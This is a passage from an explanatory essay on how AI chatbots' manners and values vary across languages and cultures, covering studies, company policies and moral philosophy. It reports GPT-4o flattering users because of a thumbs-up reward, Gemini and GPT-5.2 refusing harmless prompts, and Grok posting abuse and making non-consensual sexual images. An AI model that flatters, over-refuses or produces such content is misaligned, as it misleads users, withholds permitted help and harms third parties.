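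Small countries would probably get the worst versions. Oh and colleagues found that only seven countries in PRISM, besides the United States and Britain, had enough participants to train and test a reward model. A developer who wants a version for Somalia would have to collect the ratings first. Until then, Somali users would get the shared model or, if users are sorted carelessly, the version for a neighbouring country.

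## What conflicts have laboratories met in deployment?

A chatbot's manners can vary between users in different countries even when its developer has built only one version. Anthropic found this by comparing Claude's replies in 20 languages. *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) draws on real conversations, which outside researchers rarely get to see.

### One chatbot in twenty languages

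Anthropic took 3,307 values it had found in Claude's replies in an earlier study and merged those with similar meanings, which left 339. The list covers style, such as brevity and warmth, as well as moral values, such as harm reduction. The researchers then sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task. They drew equally from three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and from the 20 languages most used on Claude.ai, or about 5,000 conversations per model in each language. A Claude model marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in each conversation.

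Some values tend to appear together. Warm replies are often encouraging too, and less often rigorous. A statistical technique called dimensionality reduction uses such patterns to replace the 339 marks with a few axes, each running between two groups of values. The more warmth-related values a conversation contains, and the fewer rigor-related ones, the closer it sits to the warm end. These are the four axes, with the languages in which Claude leaned furthest each way:

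| Axis | Furthest towards the first | Furthest towards the second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deference (accommodating the user) or caution (guarding against harm) | Arabic | English |
| Warmth or rigor | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candor (admitting uncertainty and error) or execution (a polished, confident result) | Dutch | Indonesian |

In Hindi and Arabic, Claude showed warmth through polite language, jokes and praise for people's ideas and work. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Language made more difference on the warmth and candor axes than on the other two.

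Anthropic controlled for each conversation's task, its topic and the values the user expressed, because Hindi speakers might ask for comfort more often or write more warmly themselves. The table shows the differences that remained. Claude matching the user's tone doesn't fully explain them, at least as far as the labels captured that tone.

The four axes account for only 15% of the variation left after these controls. The average differences between models are also small. Sonnet 4.6 leaned 0.14 standard deviations towards deference, and Opus 4.7 leaned 0.24 towards caution. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random Sonnet conversation would be more deferential than a random Opus 4.7 one about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Readers would not notice this in a single reply. But a company that replaces one model with the other changes its chatbot's usual manner in every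 language at once, regardless of what local raters had approved before.

A Claude model did the labelling. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, a press report on the study, identifies it as Sonnet 4.6, which is awkward because Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three models under examination. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out that the labeller treats some languages differently.

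Hindi has three words for "you", and a model addressing a stranger will normally use the respectful one. A labeller could mistake this for warmth, much as an outsider might mistake a Japanese speaker's obligatory honorifics for deference. Translated conversations are an imperfect check, because translation tends to lose differences in politeness. Grammar is a less likely explanation for jokes or for praise of a user's work.

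The study also compares languages, so its English group includes the many Indians who write to chatbots in English. Claude was most rigorous and cautious in that group.

### The same business plan in Hindi and Russian

Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask Claude for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian. They may come away with different impressions of how good the plan is because Claude framed its assessment differently.

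Suppose the plan leaves out the rent. The Hindi reply might praise the idea and suggest adding the rent to the budget, while the Russian one might begin by saying that the profit forecast is useless without it. Both users learn about the rent, so the replies differ in manners, like the two refusals of the false letter. But if the Hindi reply offers only praise, that user may sign a lease she can't afford. Both Hindi replies would probably get the labels "warmth" and "encouragement", so an average position on the axis can't show how often Claude gives each kind of reply.

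The warmer reply may not mislead anyone, either. A reader used to generous praise may take "a promising start" as faint praise and reach the same view of the plan as the Russian reader. Anthropic did not measure what users understood, but it suggests asking them about their trust in Claude and the quality of their decisions, which would help distinguish courtesy from bad advice.

Rater norms may have played a part in these differences, but nobody has shown it. Anthropic says Claude's values vary "in ways we didn't deliberately choose", and that it doesn't know which properties of its training data are responsible. It has much more data in some languages than in others, so training for consistent values may work better in those. The kind of text also varies, and Claude might learn different habits in a language where much of the data is professional writing. Either explanation could hold even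 if no Hindi-speaking rater preferred warmth.

Anthropic is also unsure how much of the variation is desirable. Some of it may follow each language's conversational norms, and some may mean that Claude is further from its intended behaviour in certain languages. Claude's constitution names values such as warmth and honesty but doesn't specify how they should vary between languages. Anthropic says that deciding this would require weighing the views of each language's speakers.

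The caution axis is not a refusal rate, because a cautious reply can answer the question in full and add a warning. The researchers also chose the conversations for their subjective tasks, not for their risk. But Anthropic reports that its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, show differences between languages in how Claude handles sensitive requests. Laboratories therefore see the problem in their own tests as well as in outside ones, such as the comparison in which GPT-5.2 refused neutral prompts in English but not in Swahili.

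### What OpenAI lets localization change

OpenAI answers in writing the question that Anthropic leaves open. Under its February 2026 policy statement, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, localization may alter language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". The Hindi reply may therefore praise the business plan before it mentions the rent, but it may not leave out the rent because the user seems to expect praise.

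The rule rests on the levels of authority in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). Each instruction in the document has a level, which determines what can override it. Localization must not override anything above the lowest level, the guideline, except to comply with the law. These are some of the rules that matter for culture, as they stood in the version of October 2025:

| Rule | Level | What can override it |
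| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm safety boundaries | Root or system | Nothing a user or developer writes |
| Take an objective point of view | User | An explicit instruction |
| Do not lie | User | An explicit instruction |
| Do not flatter users or agree just to please them | User | An explicit instruction |
| No topic is off limits | Guideline | An instruction or a cue from context |
| Tone and style | Guideline | An instruction or a cue from context |

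OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the middle group needs an explicit instruction because having to ask for a different factual stance keeps the change visible. Writing in Hindi can be a cue about tone, but it isn't a request to hide bad news. A user's location is an even weaker cue, and it isn't such a request either.

Where to draw the line between tone and substance is also a cultural choice. The 2025 rule against lying in OpenAI's Model Spec covers white lies, though it permits pleasantries that nobody would take literally. A chatbot in a Tehran shop that told customers, out of politeness, that they needn't pay would probably break the rule, because some of them would believe the offer. Even if every Iranian rater preferred that reply, it would still be a violation unless the shop explicitly instructed the model to play along. OpenAI also wants the assistant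 to be a "firm sounding board" when people ask for criticism of their work. In some settings, holding back criticism is ordinary courtesy, but under the Spec it counts as a failure of honesty, and localization can't change that.

That line seems reasonable for advice about a business or an illness, where a hidden problem hurts the user more than blunt wording does. But the rubric still applies one standard to every culture, and someone at OpenAI had to decide which polite remarks count as untruthful.

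Judging whether an answer is balanced also requires a standard. Under the 2025 Spec, the assistant should set out laws, social norms and cultural perspectives on moral questions such as euthanasia without taking a side, but say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. One of the Spec's examples concerns the *jirga*, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. A good answer explains why communities value these councils and why some of their rulings draw criticism. Adding that modern courts should replace the councils counts as judgmental.

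OpenAI's rule that no topic is off limits is only a guideline, so the clause that restricts localization doesn't protect it. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about Tiananmen Square, and both a refusal and an answer about the square's architecture and parades count as violations. The rules on objectivity and lying fill much of the gap because they also cover misleading omissions, but an assistant that politely says it won't discuss a subject misleads nobody. A customer who wanted a regional version that avoided controversy would therefore have more room to make the assistant decline topics than to make it slant its answers.

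### Fewer rules about style

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an update to the Model Spec in August 2026, and a larger one followed on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a document built around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to what people intend. Another is care, which includes following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's summary of the announcement, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The update removes most of the detailed guidance on style, which should now adapt to what people prefer.

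The limits on substance appear to have survived the update. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found the red-line principles unchanged. In the 2025 version, these principles contain the clause on localization. Users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one because it thinks they would like to hear it.

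Rules as detailed as the old one, which called for a one-sentence refusal with a brief apology, look out of place in a document like this. A Farsi speaker may benefit from their absence if the model correctly infers from context that it should explain before refusing. But she also loses a published convention that she could have objected to. He et al. found that AI judges disagree more when a principle leaves room for interpretation, and "relevant social norms" leaves a lot. The model has to decide whose norms are relevant using whatever it learned about them in training.

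Mowshowitz disputes that everything OpenAI removed from the old Spec was style. Its instructions to love humanity and be curious seem to Mowshowitz more like values than preferences about wording. The objection also has some force for localization, because a company that can class kindness as style may change it freely in regional versions, even where people regard kindness as part of a true and complete answer and would want it protected.

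The announcement is also a statement of intent. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the new document and is testing new ways to teach it. Neither version is evidence that ChatGPT actually gives Hindi and Russian speakers the same facts.

### When the law removes part of an answer

The 2025 Spec lets localization override its rules where "legal compliance" requires it, and the February policy describes how that should look in ChatGPT. If a law requires OpenAI to leave something out, every affected reply must tell the user what type of information was removed and why. It need not reveal the missing content. OpenAI also promises to identify any added information.

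Albergotti (2026) gives a hypothetical case in the Semafor article *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*. In a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ content, a user who asks about gay rights might get a message that the request violates local law. The user would then know that information was missing because of the law, rather than because of the facts or the company's own opinion.

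A notice like this protects her from a false impression, but it doesn't restore the balance of facts. OpenAI's promises to present a balanced view and to comply with the law therefore conflict when a law forbids one side of a subject. The assistant complies and discloses that it has done so. Disclosure in each reply is a fairly demanding form of honesty, and a government might object to it because the notice draws attention to the censorship.

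The law is separate from raters' norms, even when the two agree. If a country bans some content, a company has the same legal duty whether most raters there support the ban or oppose it. A developer who trained the ban into the model through preference comparisons, without notifying users, would make a legal restriction look like an ordinary difference in taste.

### Versions for Estonia and the Emirates

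OpenAI says it is piloting a localized ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses local curricula and teaching methods. This case concerns a school system's standard rather than rater norms or censorship. If Estonian schools teach a particular layout for long division, the assistant should use that layout, which it can do without changing any facts. History lessons would be a harder test of the policy, because writing a history curriculum also involves choosing which events to teach and how to explain them.

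On the day OpenAI published its policy, Albergotti reported in the press that the company was working with G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, on a version of ChatGPT adapted to the United Arab Emirates' language, political outlook and speech restrictions. The details were still under discussion. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. That claim rests on a single unnamed source and doesn't establish that OpenAI had agreed to this.

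OpenAI officials told Semafor that the UAE government would use this version. Other people in the country would still get the global ChatGPT, with notices where Emirati law restricts an answer. In its own statement that day, OpenAI named only Estonia and said it was exploring pilots with other countries.

The report brings together three requests that call for different answers. Fluency in the Emirati dialect is a matter of convention, and local raters are the right people to judge it. Speech restrictions are a matter of law, and OpenAI has its disclosure rule for them. A political line is what a government would like people to hear, not a convention or a law, and following it would seem to change the balance of facts, which OpenAI says localization can't do.

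Yet the plan might not break OpenAI's policy, because the commitments on objectivity and disclosure apply to products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. The 2025 Spec encourages organisations and outside developers to follow the same principles but doesn't require it. In one of its examples, a developer instructs the model to oppose affirmative action and the model complies, although a user may not know about the instruction. A ministry that wanted a model to present its policies favourably could cite that example.

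OpenAI's red lines for every deployment would still rule out mass surveillance, persecution, manipulation and the erosion of participation in civic life. A tool that drafts speeches for officials in line with government policy does the work of a press office and is probably acceptable under these terms. If the same version answered citizens' questions about a new law, people could mistake the monarchy's position for neutral information. Whether the plan fits the policy therefore depends largely on whether "for government use" means that officials read the answers or that the public does.

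The method would be regional tuning. Albergotti reports that OpenAI adapts its models to local markets with further training because retraining them from scratch would cost too much. If this training used preference comparisons, the same dataset could include both the dialect and the political line. If Emirati raters followed an instruction to favour official policy, no one could tell from the records which norms were their own and which were the government's.

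There are commercial pressures on both sides. A fund backed by G42 has invested in OpenAI, so the company is dealing with an investor as well as a customer. Albergotti also notes that users who dislike a restricted chatbot can run open models on their own machines, and that users can sometimes bypass a chatbot's restrictions with prompts. A government may therefore get less control than it pays for.

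### When users were the rater pool

OpenAI's best-documented problem with ratings was ordinary flattery. In late April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become far too agreeable, praising poor ideas and encouraging people's anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong.

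The company had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press under replies. It concluded that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Users were in effect a huge rater pool, judging answers to their own questions by their own standards, so the objections that raters come from the wrong country or follow a client's guide did not apply.

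Rater norms were clearly at issue in this case, but the conflict ran between what people approve of in the moment and what serves them later. Tuning can magnify a slight preference of this kind. In the formula for tuned odds, an extra reward of 0.1 for flattering answers would multiply their odds by 2.7 when β is 0.1. (These numbers are only an illustration, since OpenAI did not publish its own.)

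The tests before launch relied on similar judgements, and users in trials seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched the model anyway. The company later called that the wrong decision. Localized annotation carries a similar risk, because even a perfectly representative local pool of raters can reward the wrong thing. If a developer asks Hindi speakers only whether they liked the feedback on a business plan, the model may learn to leave out problems such as the rent.

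OpenAI also wrote that with 500 million weekly users across every culture, a single default could not capture every preference. It proposed letting people choose among several personalities and looking for ways to gather broader feedback on the default. Letting people choose has an advantage over regional versions, because the company doesn't have to guess from their location whether they like plain speech. The default still matters for people who never open the settings.

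### Gemini's soldiers and the blocks on Grok

In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people after users shared pictures in which it depicted historical figures, including German soldiers of the Nazi era, as people of various ethnicities. Google's Prabhakar Raghavan said publicly that the company had tuned the model to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Somebody who asks for a picture of a person walking a dog may well want that range, but the tuning failed to account for requests where such a range made no sense.

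Raghavan also said the model had become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts, so one attempt to suit everybody had produced both wrong pictures and needless refusals. Google attributed these faults to its own tuning rather than to raters' tastes or any law. The case is old and image models have changed since, but the same mistake is easy to make when tuning a language model's manners. For example, a rule to soften every refusal works well when a user asks for a forged reference letter, but badly when someone asks whether two medicines are safe together.

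Governments have intervened more directly against Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 the press reported that a Turkish court had restricted access to some of Grok's posts after it insulted President Erdoğan, the country's founder Atatürk and religious values. Turkish law punishes insults that would be legal in many other countries, so the court was enforcing a local norm about respect, and raters had little to do with the dispute. After Grok posted antisemitic messages in the same week, xAI apologised and said a change to the system around the model had led it to echo users' extreme posts.

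In January 2026, Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. Both countries restored access within about a month. Regulators in Britain and the European Union objected to the same images, so the blocks should not be attributed to conservative taste in two Muslim-majority countries. The main issue was harm to the people shown, who took no part in the conversation, so users' ratings would not record their wishes.

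X, the social network through which most people used Grok, responded by announcing two measures. It would stop all users from editing photographs of real people with Grok to show them in revealing clothing, and it would block the generation of such images of real people in places where they are illegal. The second measure made refusal depend on local law. A woman in a country without such a law would have less protection, even if she objected to the images as strongly as anyone in Jakarta.

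## Do raters' preferences have any moral authority?

Whether a developer should defer to raters depends on what the raters are judging. When native Persian speakers say that a passenger should insist on paying the driver, an outsider would be foolish to argue. But if most users in some country enjoyed making sexualised images of real women, their ratings would favour a model that made more of these images, and few people would say that the ratings made this right.

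### What a choice is evidence of

Suppose a rater in Jakarta compares the two refusals of the false letter and picks the indirect one. She may like gentle prose, which is a taste. She may think that people in Jakarta expect to hear "no" that way, which is a judgement about convention. Or she may think it wrong to humiliate somebody who has asked for help, which is a moral judgement. The dataset records the same choice in each case. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that preferences in general bundle people's values with other signals, and that a ranking doesn't show why anyone holds a preference.

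Her reason determines how widely her choice applies. If she is expressing her own taste, she can hardly be wrong, but a developer learns little about anyone else's. If she is reporting a convention, she is making a claim about her neighbours too, and a survey of them could show that she is mistaken. If she is making a moral judgement, she probably thinks it would be wrong to humiliate people in Chicago as well, and even unanimous agreement in Jakarta couldn't prove her right.

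Developers can separate some of these reasons by asking people both what they would do and what would be socially appropriate. When Borah and colleagues asked both questions, participants in Brazil and India were more willing to depart from a custom themselves than to call the departure appropriate. Participants in the United States showed the reverse pattern. The gaps were modest, but a developer who asked Indians only what they would do would conclude that the custom is less strict than Indians think it is.

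The kind of evidence also affects whom to recruit. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a developer who wants to know what a community thinks needs a representative sample of it, or people who are good at detecting its opinions. To find out whether an answer is actually harmful, the developer needs people who know about the harm, even if they are few and unusual. (Whether a fair procedure could give raters a right to decide, as jurors have, is a separate matter from whether they are correct.)

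### Pyjamas at school

Since the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his collaborators have tested whether people distinguish conventions from moral rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes the method. A child hears about someone who hits a classmate or wears pyjamas to school. If she says it was wrong, the researcher asks why, and whether it would still be wrong at another school, in another country, or if the head teacher allowed it. Turiel counts the rule as moral for her if she thinks it holds everywhere and no authority can lift it, and as a convention if she thinks it is local and an authority can change it.

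By age four, most children gave systematically different answers about the two sorts of case. They thought hitting was wrong everywhere, whatever the head teacher said, because it hurts, but that wearing pyjamas to school was wrong only where the school had a rule against it. Turiel concluded that moral rules concern harm, justice and rights, while conventions help people coordinate.

An annotation project could use the method with little extra work. A rater who dislikes the blunt refusal could say whether an open "no" would still be rude in a country where everybody talks that way. If she says it wouldn't be, she is reporting a convention.

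The method sorts judgements by kind but can't show that any of them is true. Someone who thinks left-handedness is wicked everywhere, even where it is permitted, has made a moral judgement by Turiel's test and is still mistaken. According to the encyclopedia, researchers sometimes treat "this is a moral judgement" as if it meant "this judgement is right", and a developer reading raters' comments could easily do the same.

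### A widow who eats fish

The anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues argued that Turiel had drawn the line between morality and convention where Western people draw it. They compared residents of a temple neighbourhood in Bhubaneswar, India, with middle-class Americans in Chicago. The Indian participants judged it a moral offence for a widow to eat fish two or three times a week, and for a son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death. The Americans saw nothing wrong with either.

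Turiel's group replied that both sides condemned harm but disagreed about the facts of what causes it. Many people in Bhubaneswar believed that fish would stir the widow's sexual appetite and lead her to offend her husband's spirit, and that the chicken would deprive the father's soul of salvation.

To test that reply, Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, wrote stories about acts that offend people but hurt nobody. In one, a woman cleans her toilet with the national flag. In another, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. The researchers read five such stories to 180 adults in two Brazilian cities and Philadelphia, and asked whether anyone was harmed. Participants named a victim other than the person who did the act in only 13% of cases. They also said whether it would be all right for another country to have such a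 custom. This is how often they said no:

| City | Adults of low social status | University students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recife (poorer, north-eastern Brazil) | 70% | 26% |
| Porto Alegre (richer, southern Brazil) | 64% | 29% |
| Philadelphia | 63% | 14% |

Social class mattered far more than country. The students in Recife answered much more like the students in Philadelphia than like poorer people in their own city. The class gap remained when the researchers kept only answers from people who had called the act harmless and said it would bother them to see it, so Turiel's reply can't explain the gap.

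Haidt and colleagues didn't ask whether an authority could permit the act, which is half of Turiel's test. Two later studies led by the psychologist Renatas Berniūnas did ask, and also found that people made moral judgements about acts they considered harmless. But according to the encyclopedia, "the jury is still out" on whether Turiel's definition holds across cultures.

Shweder's own explanation is that people reason about morality in three codes. The ethics of autonomy deals with harm, rights and choice, the ethics of community with duty, rank and respect, and the ethics of divinity with purity and the soul. Secular Western societies have developed the ethics of autonomy most. A rater who relies heavily on the ethics of community may regard the wrong form of address for an elder as a failure of duty, while the developer considers it a stylistic mistake.

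This should worry a company that plans to localize "tone" and keep "substance" fixed. Its staff are mostly graduates in rich cities, so they resemble the students in the right-hand column. They will tend to treat some things as matters of manners that many of their raters, including poorer ones in their own country, regard as moral.

### The argument for deferring to raters

With conventions, at least, there is a good argument for doing what local raters say:

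1. A convention binds people because their group expects it.
2. Competent members of a group know best what it expects.
3. So a developer should let their judgement settle matters of convention.

The evidence mostly supports the claim about competence. Native speakers could answer nearly all of Guo and colleagues' questions about social norms without looking anything up. They also know where a norm is contested, which could explain why Borah and colleagues' participants agreed least about scenes set in their own countries. If raters split evenly, the group may not expect anything in particular.

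We still need a reason for a model to do what people expect. An ordinary one is that flouting a convention insults or confuses people who rely on it. That reason isn't specific to any one culture, and it also limits when a model should follow a convention. For example, a shop's chatbot that followed Iranian etiquette by politely refusing payment would confuse customers, so avoiding confusion is a reason to depart from the etiquette there, even though it is a reason to follow it elsewhere.

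A group's expectations can plausibly explain why a convention binds its members, but not why a moral rule does. If a whole town approved of beating servants, the servants would have no less reason to complain. Someone could also know exactly what the neighbours think without knowing what is right.

Most raters who make moral judgements would say that those judgements apply in other countries too. Of the poorer adults in Recife, 60% said that eating the family's dog would be wrong elsewhere as well. A developer who recorded this as a Brazilian norm and applied it only in Brazil would be overruling them while claiming to defer to them. And if raters elsewhere said with equal conviction that nobody anywhere should stop the family from eating its dog, applying different norms in different regions could not satisfy both groups.

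Raters' moral judgements can still be useful as testimony. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* points out that people in a given situation often foresee harms that outsiders miss, and that a developer who wants this knowledge should look for a wide range of raters instead of a proportional sample. One Somali woman who explains why an answer would endanger her may tell a developer more than a hundred raters who preferred that answer. But the developer is then weighing her explanation, and how many people share her preference matters much less.

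### From "cultures differ" to "no norm is better"

Extending deference to moral questions requires the further premise that a group's own standards determine what is right for that group. Moral relativists defend versions of this premise. Wong (1998), in *Moral relativism*, distinguishes metaethical relativism, the doctrine that no single morality is true or most justified, from two claims that people often confuse with it. Descriptive relativism is about how far moralities actually differ. Normative relativism is the view that people must not judge or interfere with others who live by a different morality.

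Moral differences between cultures, however large, don't prove that morality is relative to culture. People once disagreed about whether the earth moves, and one side was wrong. Still, relativism is often inferred from such differences. In 1947, while the United Nations was debating human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that values are relative to cultures and that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) explains that a relativist also has to show that moral disagreements would survive once everyone had the facts and reasoned well. The dispute about the widow's fish might not survive, since so much of it depends on beliefs about diet and spirits. The relativist then has to rule out scepticism, on which nobody's moral judgements are justified, including those of the local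 majority.

Philosophers have developed more careful versions. Gilbert Harman argues that telling someone she ought to do something implies that she has a reason that could move her. On his account, people usually have such reasons because they have tacitly agreed with others on how to behave, so "you ought to" applies among the parties to an agreement. This explains why moral criticism of distant strangers can feel pointless. But people with power shape agreements to suit themselves, and a servant who went along with the town's arrangement because she had no choice hasn't obviously given it any authority over her.

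David Wong holds that more than one morality is true but many are false. In his view, the functions of morality are to help people cooperate and to help individuals flourish. Human needs limit which moralities can do this, but several can, and they may rank the same values differently. For example, one may put family and community first, and another individual rights. Wong also thinks that any adequate morality requires people to seek peaceful, non-coercive relations with those they disagree with. Relativism alone can't establish this requirement for everyone, because if all moral truth is local, the claim that people should be tolerant is only locally true.

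Wong's view is the more plausible of the two, and it would give a developer some reason to let models in different places weigh family duty differently. Neither view implies that raters should make the decision. A relativist can say that people misread their own society's deepest standards, as opponents of slavery said of their fellow Americans, so a majority of raters may be wrong even by the standards of their group. It is also unclear which group counts. A Catholic in Sweden belongs to two groups that disagree about abortion, and relativism doesn't determine which one she, or the developer, should follow.

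### Rights with a history

Universalists reply that people have some moral claims that their own community cannot override. A right to safety that depended on the community's approval would be useless to the people who most need it. They add that moralities differ less than the anthropologists of 1947 thought. Versions of the Golden Rule appear in the *Analects* of Confucius and in Buddhist texts, and many otherwise different societies condemn lying, stealing and killing. The international human rights movement is also evidence of broad agreement.

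Critics answer that lists of rights have a cultural history too. When the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, it had 58 members, and colonial powers still ruled much of Africa and Asia. The declaration's emphasis on the individual fits Shweder's ethics of autonomy better than his ethics of community or divinity. A model that follows a constitution drawn partly from the declaration is therefore still shaped by culture, as the survey of Claude's values suggests.

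But a norm's origin doesn't determine whether it is right. Rejecting a right because Europeans wrote it down is the same kind of mistake as inferring relativism from disagreement. The history is a better reason to be modest about details. Universalists have a stronger case for rules that many traditions reached separately than for ranking privacy above family duty. Broad rules also leave many specific cases undecided. For example, nearly everyone condemns lying, but people still disagree about what to tell a dying parent.

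### An indirect refusal

Relativists and universalists can agree about the false letter. How to decline is largely a matter of convention, so the model can follow local custom as long as the user can tell that the answer is no. It can even follow the preference of a rater who thinks it is morally wrong to give an elder an open "no", since a gentle refusal harms nobody else.

Whether to write the letter is a different question, because the employer who would rely on it is outside the conversation. Raters in every region might prefer the model that just writes it, but they would be judging as users. Their preference would show that the letter is convenient for the user, not that the employer has no complaint. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests aligning an assistant with standards that suit its social role and that everyone with a stake has negotiated, instead of with its users'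 preferences. That would include the employer, who has a stake even without using the chatbot.

### A fatal diagnosis

Manners and morals are harder to separate when a patient has a fatal illness. *Cultural Diversity at the End of Life* reports that doctors in some countries conceal grave diagnoses because telling the patient may seem disrespectful, impolite or even harmful. Whether telling the patient is impolite seems to depend on convention, but whether it is harmful is partly a factual question. Families often fear that the news will take away the patient's hope, and doctors can study whether it does.

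Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995), in *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, interviewed 800 people aged 65 or over at senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. They asked about a patient with incurable cancer:

| Group | Doctor should tell the patient about the cancer | Doctor should tell the patient that death is likely | Patient should decide about life support |
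| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% |
| African American | 88% | 63% | 60% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% |

At least 90% of every group wanted the doctor to tell the family. Most Korean Americans (57%) thought the family should decide on life support.

These differences are large, and ethnicity predicted the answers better than income, education or religion did. They are still a poor basis for a rule about Korean patients, because the Korean Americans were almost evenly divided, with 47% in favour of disclosing the cancer. If the other 53% preferred silence and a developer tuned a model on the group's choices, with β at 0.1 and a starting model equally likely to disclose or withhold, the tuned model would withhold the diagnosis 77% of the time. Among Korean Americans over 80, only 25% favoured disclosure, against 52%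 of the younger ones. Among Mexican Americans, 83% of those who used more English and mixed more with English speakers favoured it, against 60% of those who did so less.

Attitudes also change over time. In 1961, 90% of American doctors in one survey did not tell patients that they had cancer. By 1979, 97% had a policy of telling them. A model tuned on American doctors' preferences in 1961 would have learned to conceal the diagnosis. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) calls it a widely recognised problem that tuning treats preferences as uniform and fixed, and preferences about disclosure vary between people and change over time. In Berkman and Ko's *Preferences for disclosure of information about serious illness* (2009), most of a small group of older Korean immigrants in New York wanted doctors to tell the patient.

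A relativist who wants to follow the group's standard will struggle to find one in these figures. A universalist who insists on telling every patient everything will tell some who don't want to know, and Blackhall and colleagues remark that forcing autonomy on them may be another version of "doctor knows best". They recommend that doctors ask each patient whether she wants the information and the decisions, or would rather leave both to her family. This is a universalist answer because it gives every patient the last word, but it lets her choose the family-centred way. The question itself can alarm people, but a doctor can reduce the alarm by asking before the tests, when there is no bad news to hide.

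Either side may consult a chatbot. If the patient pastes in her own scan report and asks what it means, a regional norm of silence does not justify misleading her. The model can still soften the wording and check how much detail she wants.

If a daughter asks a model to help her explain her mother's illness to her mother without the word "cancer", the mother isn't part of the conversation. Raters who imagine themselves as the daughter can judge which words would sound kind, but not whether this mother wants to know, so the model should ask the daughter whether her mother has ever said. The daughter's guess may be wrong in a way that a cultural stereotype wouldn't predict. The review *What are the palliative and end-of-life care needs and preferences* describes interviews with 24 Latina women with advanced cancer who worried about burdening their families with the truth.

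### A son who comes out

One of Pourdavood's requests to Claude came from a father whose son had come out as gay. The father's own parents wanted him to say that being gay is wrong. In a country where most people think homosexuality is never justifiable, local raters would probably prefer advice that sides with the grandparents.

Under plain relativism, the majority's verdict binds the son as well. Under Harman's version, that is doubtful, because the son may never have joined the agreement he is supposed to have broken. Wong requires a morality to help individuals flourish, and thinks people develop a secure sense of who they are in close relationships such as the family. A code that requires fathers to reject their sons is bad for both flourishing and family relationships, though Wong would allow a code that expects the son to show his grandparents more deference than a Swede would.

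Universalists say that the son's claim to safety and equal respect doesn't depend on where he lives. They have to argue for this from the general principles of the 1948 declaration, because it doesn't mention sexual orientation. They also face raters who sincerely believe that acceptance would endanger the son's soul. Like the people who condemned the widow's fish, these raters think they are preventing harm, and a vote can't settle whether they are right.

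Bad advice would harm the son most, and he is neither the user nor, probably, one of the raters. The number of people who want him condemned is therefore no reason for a model to recommend it. But local raters do know things that the model needs, such as what could happen to him if the neighbours found out, how a man can disagree with his own parents without breaking with them, and whether the subject can be raised at a family meal. Suppose an Egyptian rater rejects an answer that tells the father to announce his support over dinner. The developer should find out whether she objects to the support or to the announcement, because she is an authority on what Egyptian families discuss at dinner but has no special standing to decide whether a father should stand by his son.

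## Who is entitled to choose the norms?

If a developer asks an Egyptian rater about dinner conversation but not about whether a father should stand by his son, somebody has decided which questions she gets to answer, and that decision needs a justification too. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that developers should look for a fair way to choose principles rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Reasonable people hold different beliefs about value, so even someone who had found the true theory couldn't convince everyone else with evidence and argument. Building it in would mean imposing it on people who weren't convinced.

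Gabriel describes three ways to choose the norms. Developers could look for principles that people across the world already share for different reasons, with human rights as the leading candidate. They could ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or their place in society, a condition the philosopher John Rawls called a veil of ignorance. Or they could combine people's actual views through voting and discussion.

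Someone still has to choose the method and run it. *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) therefore separates first-order choices, about which values to use and how to measure them, from second-order choices, about who has legitimate authority to make first-order choices and by what process. When OpenAI told its contractors in 2022 to put helpfulness first, it made a first-order choice. Whether it had legitimate authority to do so is a second-order question. Developers usually leave their assumptions about legitimacy implicit, as Kasirzadeh observes in the talk *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024).

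### Who could claim a say

AI companies now make most of these decisions, and their claim to do so rests on more than owning the models. A company can see risks that a rater comparing two answers can't, such as the use of its model for mass persuasion, and courts can hold it responsible afterwards. But knowing about these risks doesn't help its staff judge how a grandmother in Manila would like to be told "no". A company also answers mainly to its owners, who may profit from a model that flatters people.

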